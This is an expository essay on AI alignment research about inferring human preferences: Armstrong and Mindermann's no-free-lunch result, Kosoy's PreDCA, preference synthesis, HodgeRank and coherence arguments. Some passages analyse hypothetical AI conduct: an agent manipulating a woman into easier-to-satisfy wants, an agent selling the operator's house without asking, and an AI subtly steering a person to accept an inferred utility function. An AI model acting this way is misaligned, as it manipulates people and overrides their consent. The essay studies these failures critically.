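The tie is one case of a general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

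They assume that the observer already knows her policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise. This is the most that a world model could supply. More observation can't help at that point, and yet many pairs remain compatible, including three that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward | What the person supposedly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always outputs π | 0 for everything | Nothing |
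| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | To do exactly what she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | To do anything except what she does |

The middle row is the copying function from the train example.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always output π. This is the first part of the no-free-lunch result. The second part concerns regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy. For any policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

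For example, suppose the agent must choose between two actions, and the person's reward is +1 for one and −1 for the other. If the agent doesn't know which is which and picks one, its regret could be 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever action is better, and no strategy can guarantee less. "High regret" therefore means that an agent could follow an inferred reward function faithfully and still score very badly on the person's real one.

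Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that preferring simple pairs doesn't rule out the degenerate ones. Extra instructions can make the program for the simplest compatible pair apply the planner to the reward, wrap the resulting policy in a planner that ignores its input, and output that planner with a reward of zero. If the original program takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 200, the pair in which she wants nothing has a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. Similar instructions produce the other two, so all three are close to the minimum complexity in any programming language in which these operations are short.

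Reversing a pair of planner p and reward function R is just as easy. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R. Adding two minus signs therefore turns any sensible account of a person into an account of someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

The argument that simplicity favours the wrong answer also requires the sensible pair to be much more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their main argument is that a sensible pair has to specify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational.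 When researchers asked which choices in Allais's gambles were rational, respondents gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

This reasoning has a gap. Under a prior proportional to 2^(−K), just 20 extra bits make a planner-reward pair about a million times less probable, so a pair near the minimum complexity can still be far less probable than the simplest one. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour happened to apply her real planning habits to her real goals, the sensible pair would be more probable than the degenerate ones. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it would be a lucky coincidence. The shortest program could also give the reward the wrong sign. If the simplest description of an animal's behaviour is "minimise pain", the shortest pair may have pain as the reward and a planner that picks the lowest value.

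Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs stay simple when the measure also counts running time. A rule requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures that use one of these pairs in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### Assuming that people get what they want

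Simplicity can't distinguish among the compatible pairs, so a normative assumption is needed. A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* raised Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and the reply was that the proposal does make such an assumption, because its prior favours utility functions by which the person is intelligent. This prior disfavours two of the three degenerate pairs. If the person wants nothing, all policies tie, so p is 1 and g is zero. If she wants anything except what she does, every policy does at least as well as hers, so g is again zero.

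The copying function remains a candidate because it gives her the highest possible g. Whether it scores best overall depends on ξ. In the train example, ξ made all policies equally likely, so describing an exception took about as many bits as it added to g. Kosoy's answer in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is, in effect, to favor simplicity in policies too.

Suppose a random policy is the output of a random program, so that a policy with an n-bit description has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ. A goal that takes k bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ divided by the chance that a random program does as well at it as the person does. If a woman's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, the copying function, which rewards only doing exactly what she does, also takes about 1,000 bits. A random program matches her behaviour with a chance of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the copying function's weight is about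 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰/2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1. If "keep a beautiful garden" takes 50 bits, and a random program does as well at it as she does with a chance of 2⁻³⁰⁰, its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰/2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2²⁵⁰. The garden goal has a much larger weight because its short description accounts for a large part of the long description of her behaviour.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops this into a measure of how agentic any policy is. Kosoy concludes, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that one can ascribe a utility function based on behaviour alone. She is probably right that the problem of the copying function can be solved, but the solution is itself a normative assumption that a goal people pursue effectively is likely to be their own.

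The assumption matters most where people fail systematically. The smoker who is trying to quit is very good at obtaining cigarettes and bad at giving them up, so the formula would tend to favour the goal of smoking over the goal of quitting. The formula is also very sensitive to small differences. If "impress the neighbours" takes 10 more bits than the garden goal but raises g by 20, it becomes about a thousand times more probable than the garden goal, whatever the gardener would say.

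*Finding Goals in the World Model* concedes that people may have low g when measured against the utility functions they would endorse. The method would then return a simple function whose best outcomes the operator would reject. The post considers it more likely that people are imperfect but fairly good maximisers of something close to what they want, and treats this as an empirical question. It also suggests that the weight given to a candidate utility function should rise with g only up to a point and then fall, because people aren't perfect agents.

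Kosoy expects a unique utility function only in the limit of unbounded g. She points out that a perfect agent has no use for an assistant that plans better, and that for anyone less than perfect, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of better planning. Even in the limit, uniqueness is unproven. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectured that any two utility functions for which the same ideal policy is optimal must be equivalent in a certain local sense, but according to a later note, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true.

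### Short rules and a look inside

Even if human preferences are very complex, a normative assumption strong enough to identify them need not be equally complex. A short rule can pick out a long reward function, just as a short program can unpack a very large compressed file.

A rule for inferring an agent's reward could scan the agent's code for three things: a component that assigns numbers to histories, a component that takes those numbers and outputs actions, and a guarantee that the agent always acts by running the second on the first. If it finds all three, it returns the first component as the agent's reward. Otherwise, it returns zero. The rule is only a few lines long, but it works on programs with enormous reward functions if their code is laid out clearly. It would return zero for a human brain. A rule for people would need to include a lot about how people think, but it could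 still be far shorter than a list of what they want.

This rule also uses more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a poker hand between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants his money and is relying on the odds, or perhaps because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

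One possible version of Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the code would know which one Alice was using, provided that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

Brains and neural networks don't come with labelled variables. The world model adds another obstacle because its training rewards only correct predictions. It might predict Alice's call without containing either algorithm, and then nothing inside it would distinguish the two motives. Kosoy tentatively suspects that a more developed version of her measure would count part of a person's inner mental life as behaviour. The policy would then include Alice's thoughts about Bob as well as her bets, but the world model would have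 to predict those thoughts too.

### Finding the person in the network

So far we have assumed that someone has already extracted the operator's policy. *Finding Goals in the World Model* says it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations a neural network is running. In the comments, one of the researchers suggests searching over parts of the network, or over pairs of regions in its activation space, but isn't very confident that either would work. Computing g also requires replacing the operator's policy with random ones and predicting what would happen, so the network needs a part that corresponds to her policy and that researchers can replace.

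A commenter asked why anyone with tools this good would still need the formula. They could find which set of preferences becomes active when the model processes footage of the operator and read it off directly. The reply was that the formula allows weaker tools to be used. A crude method could propose many candidate computations, most of them not agents, and g would filter them. Because g measures what a computation achieves rather than how it is built, the filter should still work if an advanced model represents people in a way no human would recognise.

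But g doesn't identify the operator. Chess programs, thermometers and evolution may all have simpler goals and score higher than she does. The post relies on a separate classifier to recognise her, and says it may have to be very robust.

PreDCA has a theoretical answer to both problems. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, defines the bridge transform, a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis about the universe and determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. A program counts as running if the world would look different had the program's output been different. For example, if a computer is testing whether a number is prime, a different answer would change what appears on its screen.

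Given a list of running programs, PreDCA measures how agentic each one is (g) and looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. It discards hypotheses that contain hostile precursors and keeps candidates whose g is in the human range. The user should also be the agent with the closest causal link to the AI. For example, she may sit in the same room, read everything it outputs and appear on its camera.

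Even this leaves open where a person ends. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a person's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or signals at the boundary of the brain or the cortex, and whether they include her inner monologue. Kosoy hopes the mathematics will determine the boundary, but doesn't know how this would turn out for humans. In 2023 she still described the protocol as informal. She had by then renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and it is now called Computational Superimitation.

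### Latent states and human concepts

The operator's utility function, once found, is defined over latent states rather than friends, gardens or trains. *Values*, an introduction to values in agent foundations, describes this difficulty in general. An agent's values have to refer to its own model of the world, which is usually heavily compressed and partly wrong. Two agents will normally have different models. When an agent's model changes, its old values may no longer refer to anything, which is called an ontological crisis.

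Latent states have an advantage over raw observations because people care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. A utility function over observations could assign the same value to an end to malaria and an end to news about it. A function over latent states can assign them different values, but only if the network represents the disease separately from the news.

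The simplicity prior makes any mismatch worse, because K measures how many bits a utility function takes to define in the network's terms, not the person's. Suppose friendship takes 60 bits to define from the latent states, while a pattern of phone calls and messages takes 20. If the person's behaviour scores equally well under both, the formula makes the phone pattern about a trillion times more probable. The two would agree on her ordinary behaviour, but a powerful planner optimising for the phone pattern could produce the calls and messages without the friendships. *Finding Goals in the World Model* lists this bias towards strange utility functions among its unsolved problems.

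It also leaves open how long the sequences of latent states should be. A few seconds is too short to capture how someone wants her life to go, but computing utilities over the whole future of the universe seems impossible in practice.

Kosoy defines the reward on a separate set of states, which serves as the person's ontology, and requires each detailed model of the environment to come with a map from its own states to those. The reward then keeps its meaning when the detailed model changes. She would also like an ontology that doesn't rule out any possible observation, since the world need not fit the categories in which a person holds her values. The approach gives a precise meaning to "the same values in a different model", but it doesn't by itself supply the map from a trained network's latent states to a person's concepts.

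### Acting on an uncertain utility function

An agent that acts on inferred preferences can also change them, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent maximising expected reward may have good reason to do so. Suppose that leaving a woman alone is worth 10 by her real reward function. If the agent instead manipulates her into wanting something very easy to provide, her behaviour is still worth 9.5 by that function. The agent gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that her new wants count as her true preferences, in which case the result is worth 100. Manipulating her then has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the agent chooses it over the 10 from leaving her alone.

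PreDCA infers the utility function only from the user as she was before the AI could influence her, so the AI gains nothing by changing her later. However, PreDCA might also ignore changes of mind that she reaches on her own, unless her earlier policy already implied them.

A related problem is how the agent treats its own uncertainty. Suppose it is considering selling the operator's house. It estimates a 60% chance that selling is worth +100 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −100, while doing nothing is worth 0. Selling has an expected value of 20. Asking her first, and selling only if she agrees, has an expected value of 60. But if the agent averages the two utility functions and treats the average as final, selling is worth 20 whatever she answers. Asking first is then worth only 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the agent sells the house without asking. A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World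 Model* suspected that the proposed design would behave this way, because it extracts the utility function and handles it separately from the world model.

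## Combining partial and conflicting preferences into one utility function

If researchers can't infer what a person wants from her behaviour, they could study her mental models instead. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who proved the no-free-lunch result with Mindermann, set out a research agenda for collecting many small preferences from these models and combining them into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes this as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which an AI does most of the inference but people have to supply the right assumptions.

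The method needs a way to resolve conflicts between the small preferences and fill the gaps they leave. The same mathematics applies wherever the preferences come from, including a language model's comparisons.

### Partial preferences and their weights

A partial preference covers only a few features of a situation, within one of a person's mental models. For example, "I wish I were rich rather than poor" compares two situations that differ only in wealth. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong accepts that treating these mental judgments as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. But the judgments are facts about how the person thinks, so two people who behave identically can have different preferences.

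A person uses only a few mental models at any moment. Armstrong would therefore also include the answers the person would give to "one-step hypotheticals", which are short questions that don't put them in an unusual frame of mind. He limits the questions in this way because asking a question can create a preference that didn't exist before. He would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because a conscious plant may not be a plant in the usual sense.

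The next step groups similar preferences and extends each to all possible worlds. Fear of a mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. A weighted sum of these preferences then turns conflicts into compromises. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and they change the weights. Suppose a man's liking for comfort favours keeping £100 with weight 3, and his generosity favours donating it with weight 2, so keeping the money wins by 1. If his wish to be more generous doubles the weight on generosity, donating wins by 1. The agenda has no formula for how far a meta-preference can change a weight, though the size of the change determines the decision here. Other meta-preferences are about the method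 itself, such as wanting simple preferences to count for more.

| Step | What Armstrong specifies | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding partial preferences | Look for mental models that label one situation better than another | How to recognise such models in a brain |
| Connecting them to the world | Check which internal variables predict which external ones | How to avoid contrived matches |
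| Extending them | Cluster similar preferences and generalise | What a concept means in unfamiliar cases |
| Combining them | Weight and add, with meta-preferences adjusting the weights | How to put the weights on one scale, and what to do with preferences about their own weight |

Readers of Armstrong's agenda questioned the parts he had left open. One said that he valued positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to tell which physical systems have them, so he couldn't see how machine learning would extend that preference. Armstrong agreed that current methods couldn't do this and assigned the problem to the step that connects concepts to the world. Another reader pointed out that a person thinking about a friend has a mental model of the friend, including the friend's likes and dislikes, so the agenda needs a way to separate those from her own.

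*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences. Armstrong fills in the machine-learning steps by hand, assuming that a trained system would treat unimportant differences in wording as noise. The example therefore mostly tests how to combine preferences that have already been found.

### Five preferences that add up badly

Armstrong's *Toy model piece #5* gives a small example in which adding partial preferences goes wrong. Someone has five partial preferences, each with weight 1: A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D and B over E. Each preference adds ½ to the utility of the better outcome and subtracts ½ from the utility of the worse one.

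| Outcome | Sum | Armstrong's repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

The sum makes A and B equal, although the only direct comparison between them favours A. B ties with A because it won three comparisons and A won only two. One more preference for B over some outcome F would put B ahead of A, even though that preference doesn't involve A.

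Armstrong's repair treats each weight w as a target for the gap between two utilities. It chooses the utilities that minimise

Σ w·(w − (U(better) − U(worse)))².

The weight appears twice because Armstrong thinks a weak preference usually means both that the person sees little difference between the outcomes and that she cares little about their order. With B fixed at 0, the best fit puts A at 2/3 and C at −2/3. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 implied by their comparisons with B and the 1 reported directly. A is now above B, and extra wins for B over other outcomes don't change that.

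However, the formula can shrink an option's lead when the option gains a second advantage. Suppose one hotel is nearer the beach than another (weight 3) and also has a better breakfast (weight 1). These look like separate reasons, so the hotel should lead by 4. The formula gives (9 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gives for the beach alone. It treats the two preferences as measurements of the same overall gap, whereas partial preferences are supposed to be about different features. The agenda's weighted sum handles this case better, and the repair handles the five preferences better. *Full toy model for preference learning* suggests that there may be a cleaner method than the agenda's.

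When no chain of comparisons connects two groups of outcomes, Armstrong gives both groups the same average utility. Suppose someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and losing one finger to losing two, both with weight 1, and has expressed no other preferences. Chocolate and losing one finger both get ½, while vanilla gets −½, so losing one finger ranks above vanilla ice cream. When a commenter asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong replied that no information distinguishes the groups yet, and that he also had in mind how the result behaves when one adds a utility function that does distinguish them. Equal averages are a reasonable placeholder, but an agent that acted on them before getting that information would treat this ranking as the person's actual preference.

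### Least-squares repair and HodgeRank

Armstrong's formula becomes ordinary least squares when every comparison has equal weight. Suppose a person says she prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2, and A to C by 1. The first two strengths imply a gap of 4 between A and C, which contradicts the third. The utilities that minimise the sum of squared errors are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

| Comparison | Reported strength | Fitted gap | Remainder |
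|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The remainder is a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A by 1 each. No utility function can represent any part of it. The squared reported strengths sum to 9, the squared fitted gaps to 6 and the squared remainders to 3, so a third of the total is cyclic. Her ranking is still transitive. The remainder measures whether the strengths add up, which is a stricter requirement than having no cycles in the order.

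*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) develops this into a general method called HodgeRank. Options are points on a graph, and each comparison is a flow along the line between two of them. The method splits the flow into a part that comes from a score for each option and a part that only runs in cycles. The two parts are at right angles, so the squares above add up. When every pair has been compared equally often, an option's score is its average margin over all the options, counting its margin over itself as zero. Adding up preferences therefore gives the right order when the comparisons are complete. It failed in Armstrong's example because B took part in four comparisons and A in only two.

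Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a certificate of reliability. They divide it into cycles among three options, called curl, and longer cycles that don't break down into triangles, called the harmonic part. If nearly all the inconsistency is curl, the ranking is probably sound on a coarse scale but unreliable among options ranked close together. In their example, diners may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. An agent built on such a ranking could safely choose between the groups, but it shouldn't put much trust in its choice of the best dish.

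### Vector fields and a neural network

Two proposals on AI alignment forums approach the same problem differently. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes both.

Aird and Shovelain (2020) consider outcomes that vary continuously, such as different levels of wealth and security. An arrow at each point shows the direction in which the person would like to move. If all the arrows point directly uphill on a single surface, the height of that surface is her utility. If the arrows form loops, she could follow them, always moving in a direction she prefers, and end up where she started. Aird and Shovelain propose removing this circular part with the Helmholtz decomposition, the continuous analogue of the split in HodgeRank.

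Kirchner (2022) instead trained a small neural network on comparisons between items, using the Bradley-Terry loss. When the comparisons were consistent, the network learned the correct order and spaced the items roughly evenly. It still recovered the order when 10% of the choices were random. When Kirchner introduced cycles, the network found a reasonable approximation, with the items near a cycle placed closer together. He hoped this might mean the fitted numbers capture strength of preference, since people are likely to confuse items they value about equally.

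The gaps between fitted scores are weak evidence of how strong the preferences are. With perfectly consistent choices, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so their size depends on when training stops. Small gaps are ambiguous too, because a cycle of strong preferences among three ice creams produces the same tied scores as indifference among them. One commenter suggested that an AI should perhaps point out such inconsistencies and ask the person to resolve them, which at least avoids treating strong preferences as indifference.

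### Several repairs for one set of preferences

Reasonable methods can give different rankings even for three outcomes. Suppose a person prefers A to B by 6, B to C by 3, and C to A by 1. Least squares assigns utilities of 1.67 to A, −0.67 to C and −1 to B, so it ranks C above B even though she preferred B by 3. Armstrong's weighted formula puts B above C by 0.78. Dropping her weakest preference, C over A, also puts B above C, giving the order A, B, C. If we ignore strength, dropping any one of the three preferences is an equally small change, and each choice gives a different order.

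*Pairwise ranking* (2011) compares HodgeRank with two methods that compute scores from eigenvectors of the table of comparisons. It proves that with four or more options, any two of the three methods can disagree in every possible way, even giving opposite rankings for the same data. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real preferences, which are presumably less extreme than these cases.

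A different approach, from niplav (2022), does not use preference strengths. It represents preferences as arrows between outcomes and looks for the complete, transitive ordering that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. In one example with seven outcomes, a person prefers a to b and c to d, and also has a cycle in which b beats c, c beats e, e beats f, f beats g and g beats b. Of the 5,040 possible strict orderings, 49 tie for the fewest changes. Five of the seven outcomes come first in at least one of the 49, so an agent that chooses the top outcome could justify choosing any of those five equally well.

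Unique repairs also become rarer as outcomes are added. By niplav's count, half of all possible sets of arrows between two outcomes have a single smallest repair, compared with 28% for three outcomes and 16% for four. A person's preferences can also fail to determine a single ordering when her concepts change. If she prefers fruit to nothing and then learns to distinguish apples from tomatoes, both are still better than nothing, but her old preference doesn't rank one above the other.

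The discussion of niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* includes a suggestion to let meta-preferences guide the edits, perhaps by penalizing the removal of an arrow 1.5 times as much as the addition of one. This would not change which repairs are best. Every complete strict ordering of seven outcomes has 21 arrows, so each extra removal requires exactly one extra addition, and the repairs with the fewest changes have the lowest total penalty whatever the two penalties are. To narrow down the 49, the person would have to supply more preference data by saying which specific preferences she is more willing to give up.

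Repairing inconsistent preferences over lotteries is harder still. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* finds that graphs with weighted arrows can't represent common inconsistencies in people's reported preferences between lotteries. A more general representation can, but the post offers no algorithm for repairing preferences represented that way.

Armstrong expects more than one utility function to be acceptable, and he wants one that is adequate rather than elegant. He hopes the method's many arbitrary choices won't matter much because every version will avoid disasters. For example, a strong preference against killing everyone should steer any synthesis away from that outcome. He also argues that even a rough approximation would rule out failures people can easily recognise, such as an AI that ends all human contact because relationships sometimes cause pain.

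This is plausible for disasters that people already have strong feelings about. It's less reassuring for outcomes nobody has thought of, since no partial preference covers them directly and their utility depends entirely on how the method extends existing preferences. A powerful optimiser is also more likely than a person to find such outcomes. Armstrong accepts that more research is needed to show that the idealised procedure captures what people care about.

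### Cycles that are not mistakes

All these repairs discard the cyclic part, which may contain real preferences. Jiang and colleagues note that cycles need not come from error or noise, and that one person can have them if she judges by several criteria, as with the three boxes of ornaments.

In *consistencies as meta preferences*, Armstrong describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. She keeps travelling between the three cities, but nobody is exploiting her. If a researcher recorded only which city she moved to each time, fitting utilities by least squares could give all three cities the same value, and an agent with those utilities would have no reason to take her anywhere. The cycle disappears once the options include the time, as in "San Francisco on Monday morning".

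Describing the options more finely can remove any cycle. The buyer of ornaments could treat box 1 after owning box 2 and box 1 after owning box 3 as different options, and transitivity would then rule out nothing. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences matter to her. Armstrong observes that experiments on inconsistency often use money because researchers assume that £1 has the same value however a person got it, though a coin collector might disagree. He regards the wish to be consistent as a meta-preference, so it has to be weighed against her other wishes.

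How the questions are asked can also produce cycles. A forum commenter pointed out that a person's choices between pairs may not match her choice from a set of four, and that preferences independent of context may not exist. For some of the language models Buchanan and Foster tested, adding a third, clearly worse portfolio affected the choice between the other two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related objection, that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. Least squares sets an exchange rate between any two outcomes connected by a chain of comparisons, whether or not the person has one.

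Armstrong met some of these difficulties when he ranked the *Star Wars* films. He was sure *The Empire Strikes Back* was the best and *The Phantom Menace* the worst, but much of the middle depended on which criteria came to mind, and he thought his order would have been substantially different in another mood. He took this as evidence that people construct such orderings rather than discover them. He expected an AI to construct them more systematically and get a more stable result.

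A commenter doubted that this would provide what Armstrong's agenda needs, because people's choices may show statistical regularities without containing meta-preferences systematic enough for an AI to optimise safely. For example, a woman may usually favour generosity when she feels rich and thrift when she feels poor. That pattern would help predict her choices, but it doesn't determine which mood should set the weights. Armstrong had already conceded in the post that some of his own supposed meta-preferences looked more like ordinary preferences, and that this part of the agenda would need improvement if the category wasn't clear. He thinks people have no fully consistent preferences to find, so an AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

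That leaves nothing definite to check the approximation against, and asking the person may not settle whether it is right. Armstrong predicts that if an AI tells someone what she really prefers, she will almost inevitably disagree, partly because people dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving her in constructing the utility function. He also suggests that the AI might subtly steer her towards accepting the function if it seemed safe enough, but then her agreement would no longer be evidence that it was right.

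### What a repair needs as input

All of these methods need preferences as input. Without any comparisons, least squares gives every outcome the same utility, and minimal editing accepts every strict ordering. If someone reverses all her answers, the size of the cyclic part doesn't change, so the certificate of reliability, like any check for coherence, can't detect the reversal.

Repair can remove cycles from a language model's answers, but it can't turn the model's preferences into the user's. Armstrong's agenda would take partial preferences from the person's own mental models. He thinks synthesizing them is fairly robust and doable, and that defining them is the tricky part.

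## Whether coherence is required, and what pretrained knowledge can replace

All the methods so far end in an ordering, or in something that a further step can turn into one. To claim that such a method solves preference elicitation, someone needs three premises:

1. A rational agent's preferences form a complete, transitive ordering.
2. The construction produces a complete, transitive ordering.
3. That ordering is the target's own.

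Premise 2 is easy to meet, with a repair step if necessary. Premises 1 and 2 together don't support premise 3, because coherence alone doesn't select one ordering from the many possible. Premise 1 still matters, because if the target's preferences have gaps, no complete ordering matches them and premise 3 is false whatever the method.

### Money pumps

The usual defence of premise 1 is the money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, starting with the rule against cyclic preferences.

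One of the examples in *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how a sensible person could end up with a cycle. A woman can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A dealer who knows this can offer her three trades:

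| She gives up | She gets | Why she agrees |
|---|---|---|
| One lump | Three lumps | It tastes better |
| Three lumps | Two lumps | It tastes the same and has less sugar |
| Two lumps and a penny | One lump | It tastes the same and has less sugar |

She now has the cup she started with and a penny less.

This is a fairly good argument against cycles, but premise 1 requires more than their absence. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference at all between A and C. Her preferences contain no cycle, but they are neither transitive nor complete. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness, so the case for premise 1 depends heavily on whether a money pump can establish completeness.

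### Gaps that nobody can exploit

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliot Thornley argues that having to choose doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because the agent can choose arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either to the other. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a preferential gap.

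Gaps in her preferences can also make her vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar, and a dealer offers her the album for both. She has no preference, so she might agree. The dealer then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. She again has no preference, so she might agree and end up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

This pump is weaker than the coffee pump because the coffee drinker preferred every trade she made, whereas the owner of the egg could have refused either trade without acting against any of her preferences. Thornley suggests that the egg's owner follow a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album.

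Thornley proves that the policy never makes the agent act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because she prefers A to B, and this leaves C, although she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and kept A, so the situation never arises.

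Thornley examines the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety often cite for the claim that an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility, and finds that none of them proves it. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

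Thornley's policy complicates elicitation because it makes choices depend on history. A woman who has turned down the egg plus a dollar will always choose the album over the egg, but if she starts with nothing she might choose either. A researcher who recorded only the first kind of choice would conclude that she prefers the album, when in fact she has no preference between the two.

### Agents that complete their own preferences

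The alignment researcher John Wentworth once held a similar view, which he describes in *Why Not Subagents?*. A market can be impossible to exploit without maximising any utility function, because traders refuse deals that make them worse off. He argued that any unexploitable agent with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto. The committee's choices are path-dependent, so it may refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one and also refuse the reverse swap.

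Wentworth later changed his mind because he came to think that the subagents would make a deal. In his example, David and John have to share one pizza, and their utilities include these:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

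Suppose David and John have mushroom half the time and can swap it for anchovy, and have anchovy the other half and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they always keep what they have, and the average utility is 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John. The contract also gives the committee a complete ordering of the three toppings, with pepperoni first and mushroom last.

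But if the offer of pepperoni is three times as common as the offer of anchovy, the same contract lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't sign. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this with a random contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They then have anchovy 75% of the time, as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom the other 25% of the time, so both averages rise by 0.25.

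Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, has used this argument against Thornley, saying that an agent with Thornley's policy should accept an offer to complete its preferences. The egg and the album can illustrate the point. Suppose that half the time a woman has the egg and can swap it for the album, and half the time she has the album and can swap it for the egg and a dollar. She has no preference in either case, so she tosses a coin. Compare this with a commitment, made in advance, to accept both swaps:

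| Outcome | Tossing a coin | Accepting both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Album | 50% | 50% |
| Egg | 25% | 0% |
| Egg and a dollar | 25% | 50% |

The commitment is better by her own preferences. Thornley's policy allows the coin tosses, because she never takes anything she likes less than what she turned down.

Thornley and his critics are partly applying different standards. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker stresses that nobody can pump resources out of a successful system, and the other also expects it not to pass up free gains. An agent with gaps in its preferences can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

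The argument for completing preferences has weaknesses, several of which *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges. It assumes that the committee ignores the future when it trades but plans ahead when it signs the contract. This makes most sense if someone else, such as a designer, sets the committee's preferences beforehand. If David and John expect different offers, they may not find terms that suit them both. The woman with the egg also has to treat her own later choices as probabilities she can adjust, and she might reasonably refuse.

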